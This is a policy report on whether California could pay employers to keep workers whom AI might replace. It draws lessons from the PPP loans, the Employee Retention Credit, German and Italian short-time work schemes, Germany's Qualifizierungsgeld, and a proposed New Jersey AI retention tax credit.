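A real rival offer shows that a company could leave, but not that money will decide where it goes. For its second headquarters, Amazon chose Virginia, which offered almost $800 million, over neighboring Maryland, which offered more than $3 billion. It also originally chose New York, which offered about $3 billion, over Newark, New Jersey, which offered more than $7 billion. Amazon, like Sears, was willing to accept less money for a location it preferred. If states often misjudge companies whose alternatives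 they can see, they will probably do worse when the alternative is a company's internal plan to replace workers with AI.

The number of jobs at risk is also harder to establish for automation than for relocation. When a company moves its headquarters, most of the jobs go with it, so a state that persuades it to stay can reasonably count nearly all of them as saved. But a company that automates may cut only a tenth of its staff. A credit based on total payroll, like Ohio's, would then go mostly toward jobs that were not at risk, even when the threat to automate is real.

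Unlike a relocation credit, a credit for keeping jobs that would otherwise be automated would not take work from another state. When Illinois outbids Ohio for a headquarters, the country gains few jobs, if any, because the jobs mostly move from one state to the other.

Moving is expensive, and a company's threat to leave usually weakens once it has renovated its old building. But the saving from replacing an employee with software can grow every year, because software tends to improve and get cheaper, so the credit needed to save the job may keep rising. A $5,000 credit might be enough to keep a claims examiner this year but far too little three years later. A state that had signed a ten-year agreement would then be paying mainly for the employees the company still needed.

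## The federal pandemic programs: the Paycheck Protection Program and the Employee Retention Credit

Unlike Ohio and New Jersey, which dealt with employers one at a time, Congress offered money to almost every small employer to keep its workers when the Covid-19 pandemic closed much of the economy in spring 2020. The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) issued about $800 billion in loans, most of which businesses never had to repay. The Employee Retention Credit, a tax credit created by the same law, has cost about $300 billion. Economists have studied the loans closely enough to estimate what each saved job cost, while the tax credit became better known for false claims.

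### A loan that became a grant

A business with up to 500 employees, or more in some industries, could apply to a bank for a PPP loan. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency, guaranteed the loans. Their size depended on payroll:

maximum loan = 10 × weekly payroll costs, up to $10 million

Payroll costs included health insurance and other benefits, but only the first $100,000 of each worker's yearly pay.

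*The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022) describes four conditions that a business had to meet over 8 to 24 weeks for the government to forgive its whole loan. The business had to spend at least 60 percent of the loan on payroll, and its total spending on payroll, rent, utilities and mortgage payments had to at least equal the loan. It could not cut wages by more than a quarter. It also had to keep as many full-time equivalent employees in total as it had before the pandemic.

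Congress loosened the rules in June 2020, after most of the loans had been made. A business that had dismissed people could meet the headcount condition if it restored its staff by the end of the year. It was exempt from the condition if it documented in good faith that pandemic restrictions kept it from fully reopening.

The payroll condition was easy to meet too. A business with 40 workers who each cost $1,000 a week could borrow $400,000 and had to spend $240,000 of that on payroll. Its normal payroll over 24 weeks was $960,000, so it could lay off three quarters of its staff and still spend enough, provided it qualified for one of the headcount exceptions. *An Evaluation of the Paycheck Protection Program Using Administrative Payroll Microdata* (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022) reports that the government had forgiven 96 percent of the 2020 loans by the time the paper was written.

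To get a Paycheck Protection Program loan, a business had to do little more than state that the pandemic had substantially affected it. Firms that employed 94 percent of all small-business workers took a loan, and banks paid out most of the roughly $500 billion in two months. By comparison, fewer than 9,000 California employers applied for Work Sharing in the first seven months of the pandemic.

### How many jobs the loans saved

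Almost every small business took a loan, so economists had few similar businesses without one to compare them with. Autor and colleagues instead compared firms just below and just above the size limit. A firm with 480 employees could usually borrow and one with 520 usually could not, but the pandemic should otherwise have affected them in much the same way. The economists tracked these firms week by week in records from ADP, which processes payrolls for about 26 million American workers.

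Employment fell equally at firms with 401 to 500 employees and firms with 501 to 600 until the Paycheck Protection Program loans began. About a month later, the smaller firms had lost fewer jobs, by about 4 percent of February staffing. The gap was under 2 percent by July and had disappeared by September.

The economists' main estimates include a wider range of firms and adjust for differences between industries and states. Eligibility raised employment by 2 to 5 percent in mid-May and by 0 to 3 percent in early December, when the estimates were too imprecise to rule out zero effect. The effect of taking a loan was larger, because some eligible firms did not borrow and some firms with more than 500 employees could. About 81 percent of firms just below the limit took a loan, compared with 27 percent just above it. Dividing the 2 to 5 percent by this 54-percentage-point difference gives an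 effect of roughly 4 to 9 percent for each borrower.

To calculate the cost of each job saved, the economists assumed that the effect kept shrinking until it reached zero in June 2021. Added up over that period, the loans saved the equivalent of 1.98 million jobs for one year:

$510 billion ÷ 1.98 million = about $258,000 per job saved for a year

Pay and benefits in these jobs averaged $58,200 per worker, so Autor and colleagues estimate that $115 billion, or 23 percent of the money, went to paychecks that workers would otherwise have lost.

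The comparison around the size limit may understate the benefit to smaller firms, which had less cash to survive on. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, the economists compared those that already had loans with those still waiting. Five weeks after approval, a loan had raised employment by about 12 percent. Including this larger effect lowers the cost per job to $169,000 and raises the share of the money that reached threatened paychecks to 34 percent.

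The remaining 66 to 77 percent went to owners, landlords, lenders and suppliers. Some of it covered bills that businesses could not otherwise have paid, so not all of it was a windfall. But business owners tend to be well off, and even under the more generous estimate, 72 percent of the loan money went to the richest fifth of households.

These costs are close to the $235,000 per job in the earlier example of a state that pays a firm for every worker it keeps, and for much the same reason. PPP raised employment by a few percent, but the loans were based on each firm's whole payroll.

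### Why other studies disagree

*Putting the Paycheck Protection Program into Perspective* (Dalton, 2022), an independent study that matched more than 3 million loans with government wage records, found a more lasting effect. Dalton, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, estimated that the program spent $12,000 to $19,000 for each month of employment it saved, counting the first 15 months after a loan. An earlier version (Dalton, 2021) counted only seven months and estimated $20,000 to $34,000.

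| Estimate | Period counted | Cost per job saved for a year | Share of money that went to saved wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues, main estimate | To June 2021 | $258,000 | 23% |
| Autor and colleagues, larger effect at small firms | To June 2021 | $169,000 | 34% |
| Dalton, earlier version | 7 months | $240,000 to $408,000 | About 24% |
| Dalton, later version | 15 months | $144,000 to $228,000 | About 43% |

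The period makes such a difference because a business received all the money at the start, so each extra month that a job survives adds to the benefit without adding to the cost. A longer period is a fairer measure of the program if the loans were still preserving jobs a year later. In a presentation of the research, Dalton reported that employment was 8.1 percent higher one month after approval and that a smaller effect lasted at least 12 months. Autor and colleagues could not reliably detect an effect after July 2020.

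The two studies also cover different employers. Dalton's wage records include the smallest businesses, where the loans helped most. The study of firms near the size limit covers those with at least 250 employees, which received only 14 percent of the money lent in 2020.

Other researchers found both smaller and larger effects. Raj Chetty and colleagues, who also used the size limit, estimated a gain of about 2 percent through August 2020 but could not rule out no effect. Several studies that compared early borrowers with later ones found much larger gains. That method can include small firms, but it works only for the first few months, because by July 2020 nearly every business that wanted a loan had one.

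Even the lowest figure in the table, $144,000, is about two and a half times what it cost to employ the average worker whose job the loans saved. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that each dollar of PPP added 36 cents to the economy's output, compared with 67 cents for each dollar of expanded unemployment benefits.

### Better aim, but too late

In 2021 Congress tried to target the money better. A business that had already borrowed could get a second loan only if it had fewer than 300 employees and had lost significant revenue. These loans, worth about $200 billion, went more often to states that had lost more jobs. But when Autor and colleagues compared firms on either side of the new size limit, they found no sign that the loans had raised employment, perhaps because the economy was already recovering.

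They concluded that Congress was right to put speed first in 2020 because the government had no system for quickly finding the small businesses in most trouble. Some other rich countries could be more selective because they had records of hours and pay. Canada, for example, at first limited its wage subsidy to employers whose revenue had fallen by 30 percent.

For future recessions, the economists recommend expanding work sharing and automating more of it, because few firms that do not need help will cut hours to get it. In California, that would mean automating the weekly forms that Work Sharing still requires.

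The need for speed is a weaker excuse with AI. Employers are unlikely to all adopt it in the same month, so a state has time to build a system for checking claims before it starts paying them.

### The Employee Retention Credit

Employers could subtract the Employee Retention Credit from the payroll taxes they owed and receive any remainder in cash, so even charities and unprofitable companies could benefit. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Cost of the Employee Retention Tax Credit* and *COVID-19 Relief* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describe how the terms became more generous.

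| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum credit per worker | $5,000 for the year | $7,000 per quarter, for three quarters in most cases |
| Fall in revenue that qualified an employer | More than 50% from the same quarter of 2019 | More than 20% from the same quarter of 2019 |

An employer could also qualify without losing revenue if a government order had fully or partly suspended its operations. In 2020 the credit covered half of a worker's wages, up to the $5,000 maximum. Over both years, an employer could collect as much as $26,000 for one worker.

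For 2020, Congress let companies that had averaged more than 100 employees in 2019 claim the Employee Retention Credit only for wages they paid people who were not working. Smaller employers could claim it for all their employees, including those who worked as much as before.

The rule for large companies probably reduced windfalls, because few employers pay idle workers for long without a reason. It also didn't help companies pay the workers they brought back. A similar rule for AI would reward employers for paying idle clerks while software did their jobs, unless the state also required training.

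### Claims that arrived years later

At first, a business could not use both PPP and the credit, and most small employers chose the loan. In December 2020 Congress retroactively allowed employers to use both, as long as they did not count the same wages twice. Businesses could then claim the credit by amending old payroll tax returns, and they had until April 2025 to do so for 2021 wages. About 86 percent of all claims were made on amended returns, which employers could file only on paper until mid-2024.

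Congress's tax forecasters originally expected the credit to cost $55 billion, then raised their estimate to $78 billion after Congress changed the terms. In 2025 Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected a final cost of $302 billion. By GAO's count, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had paid or credited $283 billion by June 2025, about 83 percent of it after 2021. The IRS processed fewer than 80,000 claims in the last three quarters of 2020, when unemployment averaged about 9.5 percent, and more than 1.6 million in 2022, when unemployment was below 4 percent.

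An employer that first learned of the Employee Retention Credit in 2023 cannot have kept a worker in 2021 because of it. Employers who knew about it in time could reduce their tax deposits right away, and some may have kept more staff as a result. But *Delivering Aid to Businesses through the Payroll Tax System* (Goodman 2023) found that most of the money arrived as a lump sum after the quarter had ended.

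Neither GAO nor Penn Wharton Budget Model estimated how many jobs the Employee Retention Credit saved. At its projected cost, the credit would have had to save about 1.2 million jobs for a year to match the $258,000 per job in the main PPP estimate. That seems unlikely because employers received so much of the money after the period it was meant to cover.

### False claims and the processing halt

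Companies known as promoters prompted many employers to claim the credit. They advertised it on radio and online and often took a share of the refund. Goodman found that using one of the most aggressive tax preparers raised a firm's chance of claiming the credit from 27 percent to 95 percent. Many other employers who probably qualified never applied. A complicated credit with little checking can therefore fail to reach cautious businesses while paying bold ones that do not qualify.

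The tax form for the Employee Retention Credit made false claims easy. Employers had to report the total wages they were claiming, but not whether they qualified through lost revenue or a government order. The IRS also could not impose its usual 20 percent penalty for excessive refund claims, because that penalty covered only income tax. If the agency caught a false claim before paying it, the employer usually risked only a refusal.

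In September 2023, with 50,000 Employee Retention Credit claims arriving every week, the IRS stopped processing new ones. During the pause, it digitized the paper forms and built a computer model to sort claims by risk. The IRS reviewed more than 1 million claims worth $86 billion and found that 10 to 20 percent showed clear signs of error. Another 60 to 70 percent carried an "unacceptable risk" of being improper, and 10 to 20 percent looked low-risk, according to the Dayton Daily News.

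These error rates can't be applied to the whole program, because most of the money had already gone out and the claims in the review came from a period of especially heavy marketing. The IRS never estimated how much it had paid improperly, although federal law required it to. GAO recommended that it still make an estimate, but the agency replied that doing so would be impractical and cost more than it was worth.

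The halt probably saved a lot of money, since the Penn Wharton Budget Model calculated that the credit had been on course to cost $567 billion. But the halt also hurt employers with valid claims. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025), an independent office within the IRS, reported a backlog of about 1.2 million claims in October 2024 and said the delays were harming eligible businesses that needed the money to pay expenses. Claims the IRS processed in early 2025 had waited an average of 546 days.

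In July 2025 Congress canceled unpaid claims for the second half of 2021 that employers had filed after January 31, 2024. It also gave the IRS six years to recover money from certain claims, extended the 20 percent penalty to payroll taxes, and set penalties for promoters who fail to check whether their clients qualify. Congress's forecasters expected these changes to save only $1.6 billion, because the IRS had already paid most of the claims.

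The IRS told GAO that by the end of 2025 it had closed every ERC claim except about 41,000 under examination or appeal. *Tri-State, First Source and the ERC refund clock* (Lundstedt, June 2026) describes how disputes over refused claims have continued in the courts.

### What payroll records can show

The IRS had payroll records for every employer that claimed the credit, but those records did not show whether the employer qualified because of lost revenue or a shutdown order. Companies normally report revenue once a year on a separate income tax return. Nobody kept a central list of state and local shutdown orders, so IRS researchers had to search for them.

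A California subsidy for jobs that AI would otherwise replace could easily repeat this mistake, because no tax form records which jobs those are. A condition based on headcount or wages would be much simpler to check, though the state would still have to choose a baseline.

About 1 million employers used both PPP and the credit, and the IRS had to check that they had not counted the same wages twice. This was difficult because some businesses had applied for loans under a Social Security number instead of an employer number, and the loan periods did not match the tax quarters. A screening program flagged 96,653 employers that had claimed the credit on original returns, and the IRS selected 652 of them for examination.

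New Jersey had a similar problem when companies claimed the same employees under two state programs. A new California subsidy would need, from the start, to identify employers and workers the same way the state's existing programs do.

### Temporary closures and permanent automation

PPP had a better chance of saving jobs than a subsidy to prevent replacement by AI would have, because many of its borrowers had lost their customers for a few months and were running out of money. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, Autor and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the employment gain to businesses that stayed open or reopened because of the loan. A company that replaces staff with software usually has customers and cash and is choosing the cheaper way to do the work, so subsidizing it to keep workers would not produce most of that gain.

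Even a short-lived effect was useful in 2020, because a waiter who stayed on the payroll until the restaurant reopened had work to go back to. A claims examiner may not have that work to go back to if software is taking it over.

The PPP baseline also assumed that demand would recover. It made sense to ask a restaurant to return to its February 2020 headcount because it would need those workers again once customers came back. An insurer that has automated a third of its claims work may never need its old headcount again, so to meet such a condition it would have to fill jobs that no longer had enough work.

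## Short-time work and retraining pay in Germany and Italy

Germany and Italy have relied on short-time work for decades, including outside recessions, so their experience also shows what happens when the lost work does not come back. This makes them natural choices for the international comparison that the executive order requests. Since 2024, Germany has also had a benefit for retraining workers whose tasks technology could take over.

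### How Kurzarbeit works

Kurzarbeit is the German form of short-time work. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Merkblatt Kurzarbeitergeld (Merkblatt 8a)* (2026), the federal employment agency's guide for employers, sets the benefit at 67 percent of lost take-home pay for workers with a child and 60 percent for everyone else:

monthly benefit = 60% or 67% × (take-home pay at normal hours − take-home pay at shorter hours)

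A worker whose take-home pay falls by €500 a month receives €300, or €335 with a child. The agency ignores pay above a ceiling of just over €8,000 a month, so the highest earners get back a smaller share of their lost pay. California's Work Sharing program reaches its maximum benefit at less than half that pay.

The employer saves the wages for the lost hours but still pays toward health, long-term care and pension insurance. Employers and workers normally split these contributions, but for the lost hours the employer pays both halves, calculated on 80 percent of the lost gross pay. The contributions total about 40 percent of the pay on which they are calculated. If someone earning €4,000 a month goes from five days a week to four, the employer saves €800 a month in wages and pays about €250 in contributions for the lost hours.

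That charge gives firms a reason to return to full hours as soon as they can. In 2009 and 2020 the government covered more of the cost to get help to firms quickly, according to *Transformation angehen statt Kurzarbeit verlängern* (Fitzenberger, Kagerl and Wolter, 2026), a policy statement from the IAB, the employment agency's research institute.

A workplace or department qualifies only in months when at least a third of its employees lose more than 10 percent of their gross pay. The employer must first try to avoid the cut, for example by using up leftover vacation or moving people to busier departments. If employees have elected a works council to represent them, the council must agree in writing. The agency can refer people on Kurzarbeit to other jobs, and it suspends the benefit for up to 12 weeks if they refuse a suitable one without good reason.

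Support normally lasts up to 12 months. The government can extend it to 24 months when conditions across the labor market are exceptional. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Vierte Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (2025) does so until December 31, 2026, at the latest. A firm can start a new period after three months without support.

The agency's guide mentions automation as a possible reason for short hours. A firm can qualify if it reorganizes in response to general economic trends, but not if the short hours result entirely from its own choices about how to organize work. The loss of work must also be temporary, with a reasonable chance that full-time work will return in the foreseeable future. An insurer might meet this test if it cut its claims examiners' hours while it prepared them for other full-time jobs. The insurer would not meet it if software had permanently taken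 over a third of the work and the firm had nothing else for the examiners to do.

Germany has a separate benefit for permanent job losses, Transfer-Kurzarbeitergeld. Workers leave their old employer and join a "transfer company", which employs them for a limited time while they train and look for work. This protects their income but not their old job. The program is also small. *Arbeits- und sozialpolitische Maßnahmen des Bundesministeriums für Arbeit und Soziales* (Springer, Schielke-Ziesing and colleagues, 2026), a parliamentary question from the right-wing AfD party, cites research that put its reach at between 10,000 and 35,000 workers.

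### What Kurzarbeit did for jobs

Nearly 1.5 million people were on Kurzarbeit in spring 2009, and nearly 6 million in April 2020. Fitzenberger and colleagues conclude that it stabilized employment in the short term in both crises and prevented a steep rise in unemployment. Most of the lost work came back within a year or two, and the scheme is meant for such temporary losses. It costs little in calmer times. In 2025 the Federal Employment Agency spent €1.3 billion of its €52 billion budget on short-time benefits, according to Sozialpolitik-aktuell's *Struktur der Ausgaben aus dem Haushalt der Bundesagentur für Arbeit 2025*.

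Paying for longer does not necessarily save more jobs. In December 2012, when many Germans feared that the euro crisis would reach them, the government doubled the maximum period of Kurzarbeit from six months to twelve. Some firms that started by May had already used up their six months by then, while firms that started in June or later could continue for up to a year. Neither group knew about the extension when it cut hours, so later differences between them should mostly come from the extra months of support.

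Christina Brinkmann and colleagues found no difference in employment between the two groups over the next 18 months, or over periods of up to four years. But wages grew by 5 percentage points more at the firms that could use short-time work for longer. Fitzenberger and colleagues interpret this as a windfall: the employers would have kept the jobs anyway, and they passed on some of the money to their staff as higher pay.

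The researchers acknowledge that few of those jobs may have been in danger, because the feared slump never reached Germany and a long boom followed. An extension might do more in a deep recession. But the study shows that a government can double the length of a subsidy and gain nothing if it misjudges the risk to jobs, and officials would have even less evidence for judging which jobs AI will replace.

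Long use of Kurzarbeit is also a sign of trouble. About 6 percent of the firms that used it between 2009 and 2018 stayed on for the maximum period. On average, firms lost about 5 percent of their staff while receiving support. Those that left the scheme early made up the loss within a year, while those that used the full period kept shrinking for months afterward. Most workers who left these firms went to other employers, and no more of them became unemployed than at firms with shorter spells.

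This suggests that many of them could have moved earlier and that the support delayed them. It does not prove this, because firms that stay on support the longest were probably weaker to begin with. If the delay is real, it lowers productivity. Fitzenberger and colleagues do not estimate the loss, but it is their main reason for opposing the current extension. They argue that German industry is in a structural crisis, with high energy prices and stronger Chinese competitors, and that long support could preserve businesses that are no longer viable.

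Their argument against long support depends partly on a shortage of skilled workers, which they expect to help people who lose their jobs find new ones quickly. A machinist can find similar work where machinists are scarce, but a claims examiner may not be able to if many insurers automate claims work in the same two or three years. Delaying the examiner's move to another job would then do less harm. Long support would still be hard to justify, because the examiner would need a new occupation rather than more time in the old one.

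Kurzarbeit has rarely included training. In the summer and autumn of 2020, only about 5 percent of workers on short hours used the time for job training. Between early 2022 and mid-2024, the Bundesagentur für Arbeit refunded part of the social contributions of firms that combined short-time work with training, but few firms took up the offer. The agency's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf einer Vierten Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (2025) called the latest extension understandable but asked for more training during it. Fitzenberger and colleagues would consider requiring training when support lasts more than about six months. They note that France and Spain did better at combining short-time work with training in the pandemic, although no reliable evidence yet shows whether this helped.

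### Italy's Cassa Integrazione

Italy's scheme, the Cassa Integrazione Guadagni, has an ordinary branch for brief falls in demand and an extraordinary branch for firms in a deeper crisis or restructuring. A firm can cut some or all of a worker's hours, and the scheme replaces about 80 percent of the lost pay, up to a monthly cap. *Subsidizing labour hoarding in recessions* (Giupponi and Landais, 2022) uses Italian social security records to study the scheme's effects on firms and workers during the Great Recession.

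Firms that used the scheme were in more trouble than firms that did not, so the economists relied on the eligibility rules instead of comparing the two groups directly. In the years they studied, the extraordinary branch was open only to firms with more than 15 employees in certain industries. A firm with 17 employees in an eligible industry could therefore get support that a similar firm with 13 could not.

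Other Italian rules, including protection against dismissal, also changed at 15 employees, so the gap between these two firms could have had other causes. To account for these, the economists subtracted the gap between larger and smaller firms in industries that could not use the scheme. They also compared the gaps before and during the recession. Any remaining difference should come from short-time work, unless something else in the recession affected only the larger firms in the eligible industries.

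This measures the effect of being eligible, but most eligible firms never used the scheme. The economists therefore scaled the result up to estimate the effect of using it, much as Autor and colleagues did for PPP loans.

At the firms that used the scheme, hours per worker fell by about 40 percent, while headcount was about 45 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. These figures imply that total hours were about 13 percent lower (0.60 × 1.45 = 0.87). These very large effects apply to firms in serious difficulty that cut hours deeply, not to the average employer.

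Giupponi and Landais also asked whether it was worth keeping these people employed. They found evidence of two reasons why, without help, firms in a recession may lay off too many people. A firm short of cash cannot afford to keep staff it will need again later, and contracts or customs may stop it from cutting wages or hours instead. Neither reason applies well to layoffs caused by AI, since companies that automate are usually not short of cash, and a California employer can usually reduce hours.

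Less productive firms were more likely to use Italy's short-time work scheme, so many of the jobs it protected were at employers with poor prospects. Those jobs could disappear once the support ended, which reduced the scheme's long-run value to workers as insurance. When the shock was persistent, the scheme also did significant harm by keeping workers from moving to other firms. Still, in the 2018 version of their study, Giupponi and Landais estimated that short-time work had stabilized Italian employment and left the country slightly better off overall.

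Giupponi and colleagues suggest making firms pay part of the cost to keep out employers with no real need for their workers, according to Bocconi University, where Giupponi works. Italy has since moved in this direction. Under a 2015 reform, employers normally pay a surcharge that starts at 9 percent of the lost pay and rises to 15 percent with longer use. Fitzenberger and colleagues want German firms that use Kurzarbeit heavily to pay higher contributions in good years. California already charges heavy users more through experience rating.

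### Better results in France and Switzerland

Research on France and Switzerland has found better results. In *When Short-Time Work Works* (2018), Pierre Cahuc, Francis Kramarz and Sandra Nevoux found that the French scheme saved jobs in the Great Recession at firms whose revenue had fallen sharply, especially those with heavy debts. At firms with milder problems, it reduced hours without saving jobs. They still calculated a very low cost per job saved compared with other employment policies, because much of the money went to jobs that were at risk.

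In Switzerland, regional authorities decide on each firm's application for short-time work. Daniel Kopp and Michael Siegenthaler's *Short-Time Work and Unemployment in and after the Great Recession* (2021) compares firms whose applications were approved with firms whose applications were rejected. Short-time work prevented layoffs rather than postponing them, and it may have saved enough in unemployment benefits to cover the scheme's whole cost.

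The differences probably come more from the economies than from the schemes. Swiss demand recovered fairly quickly after 2009, so people who stayed in their jobs soon had work again. Italy went into a second recession in 2011, which left its weakest firms with much less demand to return to. The Swiss authorities also screened applicants, which may have kept out some firms that did not need help. The studies also differ in what they measure, since the Italian one covers effects on other employers and the Swiss one mostly compares applicants with each other.

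A California program would need some sign that jobs are at risk other than a large fall in revenue. Requiring such a fall, the obvious way to act on the French result, would keep out firms with milder problems, but it would also exclude most companies that replace staff with AI, whose revenue may be growing.

### Retraining pay for jobs that technology could replace

Germany's newest benefit uses a written agreement as that sign. Qualifizierungsgeld (roughly "qualification money") started on April 1, 2024, and pays workers whose jobs are at risk from structural change while they train for other work with the same employer. Of the existing European and US schemes discussed so far, it is the closest to a subsidy for keeping workers whom AI could replace. The table compares it with Kurzarbeit, using the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Merkblatt Qualifizierungsgeld* (2024) and the agency's Kurzarbeit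 guide.

| | Kurzarbeit | Qualifizierungsgeld |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Temporary loss of work | Lasting change in the work |
| Staff who must be affected | One third, each losing more than 10% of pay | 20%, or 10% in workplaces with fewer than 250 employees |
| Benefit | 60% or 67% of lost take-home pay | The same |
| Employer's share | Social contributions on the lost hours | Social contributions and the full cost of the course |
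| Agreement | With the works council, if there is one | Works council agreement or company-level union contract |
| Length | 12 months, currently up to 24 | As long as the course, which must exceed 120 hours |

The agreement must name the parts of the business where technology could replace employees' work or that are otherwise affected by structural change. It must also describe the planned training and explain why both sides expect it to secure lasting jobs there, though a plausible forecast is enough. Very small firms do not need an agreement, according to *Qualifizierungsgeld*, the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's slides on the benefit.

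Having the works council sign the same forecast as management partly solves a problem in New Jersey, where officials had to take a company's word that its jobs were in danger. The council knows the business, but it also has a reason to agree too readily, because its members want the training. Even so, the employer gains little by exaggerating, since it receives no cash for keeping the worker, pays for the course, and loses the worker's time.

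Several other rules limit windfalls. The agency does not support training that the law already requires or that is mostly specific to the firm, and a worker can receive the benefit only once in four years. Excluding firm-specific training also protects the worker. A claims examiner who learns accounting can use it at other employers if the new job disappears too, but could not do the same with training on the insurer's own software.

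The benefit can cover part-time study. In the agency's example, a 240-hour course over six months takes 40 hours a month, about a quarter of a full-time job. The employer may make up the pay that the benefit does not replace.

The thresholds could exclude some typical AI cases. An employer with a workplace of 1,000 people must show that at least 200 need retraining, although not all of them have to take part. If software replaced a claims department of 100 there and left everyone else's work unchanged, the firm would not qualify. In a workplace of 240, 24 people would be enough. Under its instructions to staff, the agency asks for applications three months before a course starts, which could also be an obstacle, and it has discretion over whether to grant support (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, 2024).

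The benefit also gives workers only limited protection against dismissal. It stops when a worker receives notice or signs an agreement to leave, but the rules don't require the employer to keep the worker for any minimum period after the course. California's Employment Training Panel, by contrast, requires employers to keep workers for 90 days after training.

### Why take-up may be low

Official figures on the use of Qualifizierungsgeld are hard to find. In April 2026, two years after the benefit started, Springer and colleagues asked the government how many firms and employees had applied, how many dismissals it had prevented and how much of the training would have happened anyway. Use is probably low. Pusch (2024), of the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, studied firms with works councils that had introduced advanced digital technology and found that training for the technology's main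 users was long enough to qualify in just under 5 percent of cases.

That finding reflects the usual kind of training more than the benefit itself. Firms usually teach workers to use a new program, which takes days. Qualifizierungsgeld is meant for retraining workers for another occupation, which takes months and which firms attempt much less often.

Employers can also choose an older program that pays them more. It covers part of a worker's wages during training and part of the course fees, with higher rates for smaller firms. For low-skilled workers earning a vocational qualification, it covers all the fees and up to 100 percent of wages, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Qualifizierung, Weiterbildung und Fachkräftesicherung in Deutschland* (2026), a government answer to lawmakers. Firms cannot use both programs for the same person at the same time. The older program is closer to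 a retention subsidy because it pays the employer for wages, though only during training.

About 58 percent of the workers who start training under the older program come from small and medium-sized firms. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, reports that the number of employees starting supported training rose by almost 35 percent in 2024. But the total is small. The IAB counted just over 38,000 employees starting it in 2022, in a country with more than 30 million employees. It also cited a survey in which two thirds of firms did not know such support existed. California's Work Sharing program has the same awareness problem, and a new program would probably start with it too.

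### What would and would not transfer to California

The agreement would be the hardest part to copy. German employees can elect a works council whether or not they belong to a union, while most private-sector workers in California have neither a council nor a union. Federal law governs collective bargaining in private companies and overrides most state rules on it, so California could not simply create councils with the same powers. It could require a union's signature where there is a union, as Work Sharing does, and a written retraining plan everywhere else. A plan signed only by the employer would be weaker evidence than one also signed by people who know which jobs are at risk. The state could ask the affected employees to confirm what the plan says about their work, but they would have less protection than council members if they disagreed with management.

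California might not get the same results, because its dismissal law is different. Except in small workplaces, a German employer needs a valid reason to dismiss someone after six months of employment, and a large layoff usually means negotiating compensation with the works council. Keeping people on short hours can look cheap by comparison. In California, most employers can dismiss people without giving a reason or paying severance, although Cal-WARN requires notice of a mass layoff. The same subsidy would therefore change fewer decisions there. It might also spend less on jobs that employers would have kept anyway, because German law already protects some of the jobs that Kurzarbeit supports.

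California's benefit levels would be easier to change. The analyst who trains three days a week gets only $270 from Work Sharing for $1,500 in lost wages. If a third of those wages would have gone to taxes, a benefit of 60 percent of lost take-home pay would be $600, or somewhat less under Germany's ceiling. The Legislature could raise the maximum, but it would have to decide whether employers should cover the extra cost through their unemployment insurance tax.

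Germany's national government controls the whole system, from unemployment insurance to pension contributions, and could borrow heavily to expand Kurzarbeit in 2020. California runs its unemployment insurance under federal rules, which allow short-time benefits but generally do not let a state spend its unemployment fund on other things, such as course fees. California cannot waive federal payroll taxes for employers that keep their staff, though it could pay them an equivalent amount from its own budget. That budget must balance every year, so an open-ended commitment is riskier for a state than for a national government.

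California could also leave out the German rule that ties retraining to the current employer. The rule suits a carmaker that needs fewer engine builders and more battery technicians, but an insurer that has automated its claims work may not have enough other jobs for its claims examiners. Spain's pandemic scheme included incentives for people on short-time work to move to a new employer. The German employers' federation BDA also wants policy both to protect employment and to make changing jobs easier (*Strukturwandel zielgerichtet begleiten*, 2026). California could let workers keep the benefit when they change employers, so that an examiner halfway through an accounting course could take a job at another firm and still finish the course.

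## Proposals to reward employers for keeping workers as AI spreads

Few American lawmakers have proposed paying employers to keep workers whom AI could replace. Many recent AI bills in Congress would fund training for people who lose their jobs, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Most state proposals order studies of AI's effects, as MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* found in August 2026. New Jersey Assemblyman William Moen proposed the bill closest to a retention subsidy, a "human retention tax credit", in June 2026.

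### New Jersey's retention credit

The New Jersey Legislature's *New Jersey Artificial Intelligence Workforce Transition Act* (2026) would offer companies a credit of $3,000 a year for each full-time equivalent employee "retained above the baseline headcount," up to $750,000. The baseline is the number of people the company employs on the day the law takes effect. The credit would last five years. To claim it, a company would submit payroll records and attest that it had deployed an AI system that year.

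Read literally, this credit rewards hiring by companies that use AI and pays nothing to a company that only keeps its existing staff. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 full-time employees when the law takes effect, and software could replace 100 of them. The insurer would receive nothing whether it kept all 1,000 or cut the 100 jobs, because neither choice would put it above its baseline. It would earn its first $3,000 by hiring a 1,001st employee.

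That is probably a drafting mistake. The statement attached to the bill describes a reward for employers "who maintain worker headcount while deploying AI," and MultiState understood it the same way. Lawmakers could fix the wording by paying for every employee as long as the company stays at or above its baseline. The insurer would then reach the $750,000 limit with its first 250 employees, which comes to $7,500 for each of the 100 jobs it might have cut. But an insurer of the same size that never planned to cut anyone would also collect $750,000. For an employer ten times as large, with 1,000 jobs at risk, the limit would be only $750 per job.

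The bill also counts each part-time employee as one person in the baseline but uses full-time equivalents for the credit. A store chain with 600 full-time and 400 half-time employees would have a baseline of 1,000 but only 800 full-time equivalents. It would have to add the equivalent of 200 full-time workers to reach its baseline.

The condition about AI is easy to meet. The definition covers large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so a company that used one to draft customer letters could probably qualify. The company can earn the credit even for jobs that its AI doesn't threaten.

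Another part of the bill could help the state identify jobs at risk. An employer with 100 or more employees would have to notify the state 90 days before introducing an AI system that it expects to eliminate or substantially change 25 or more positions. The notice would list the number and type of jobs. The bill does not connect these notices to the credit, but a later version could limit the credit to jobs listed in a notice. Employers would then have a reason to list jobs they never meant to cut, though they might hesitate because the state would publish the notices, where their own staff could read them.

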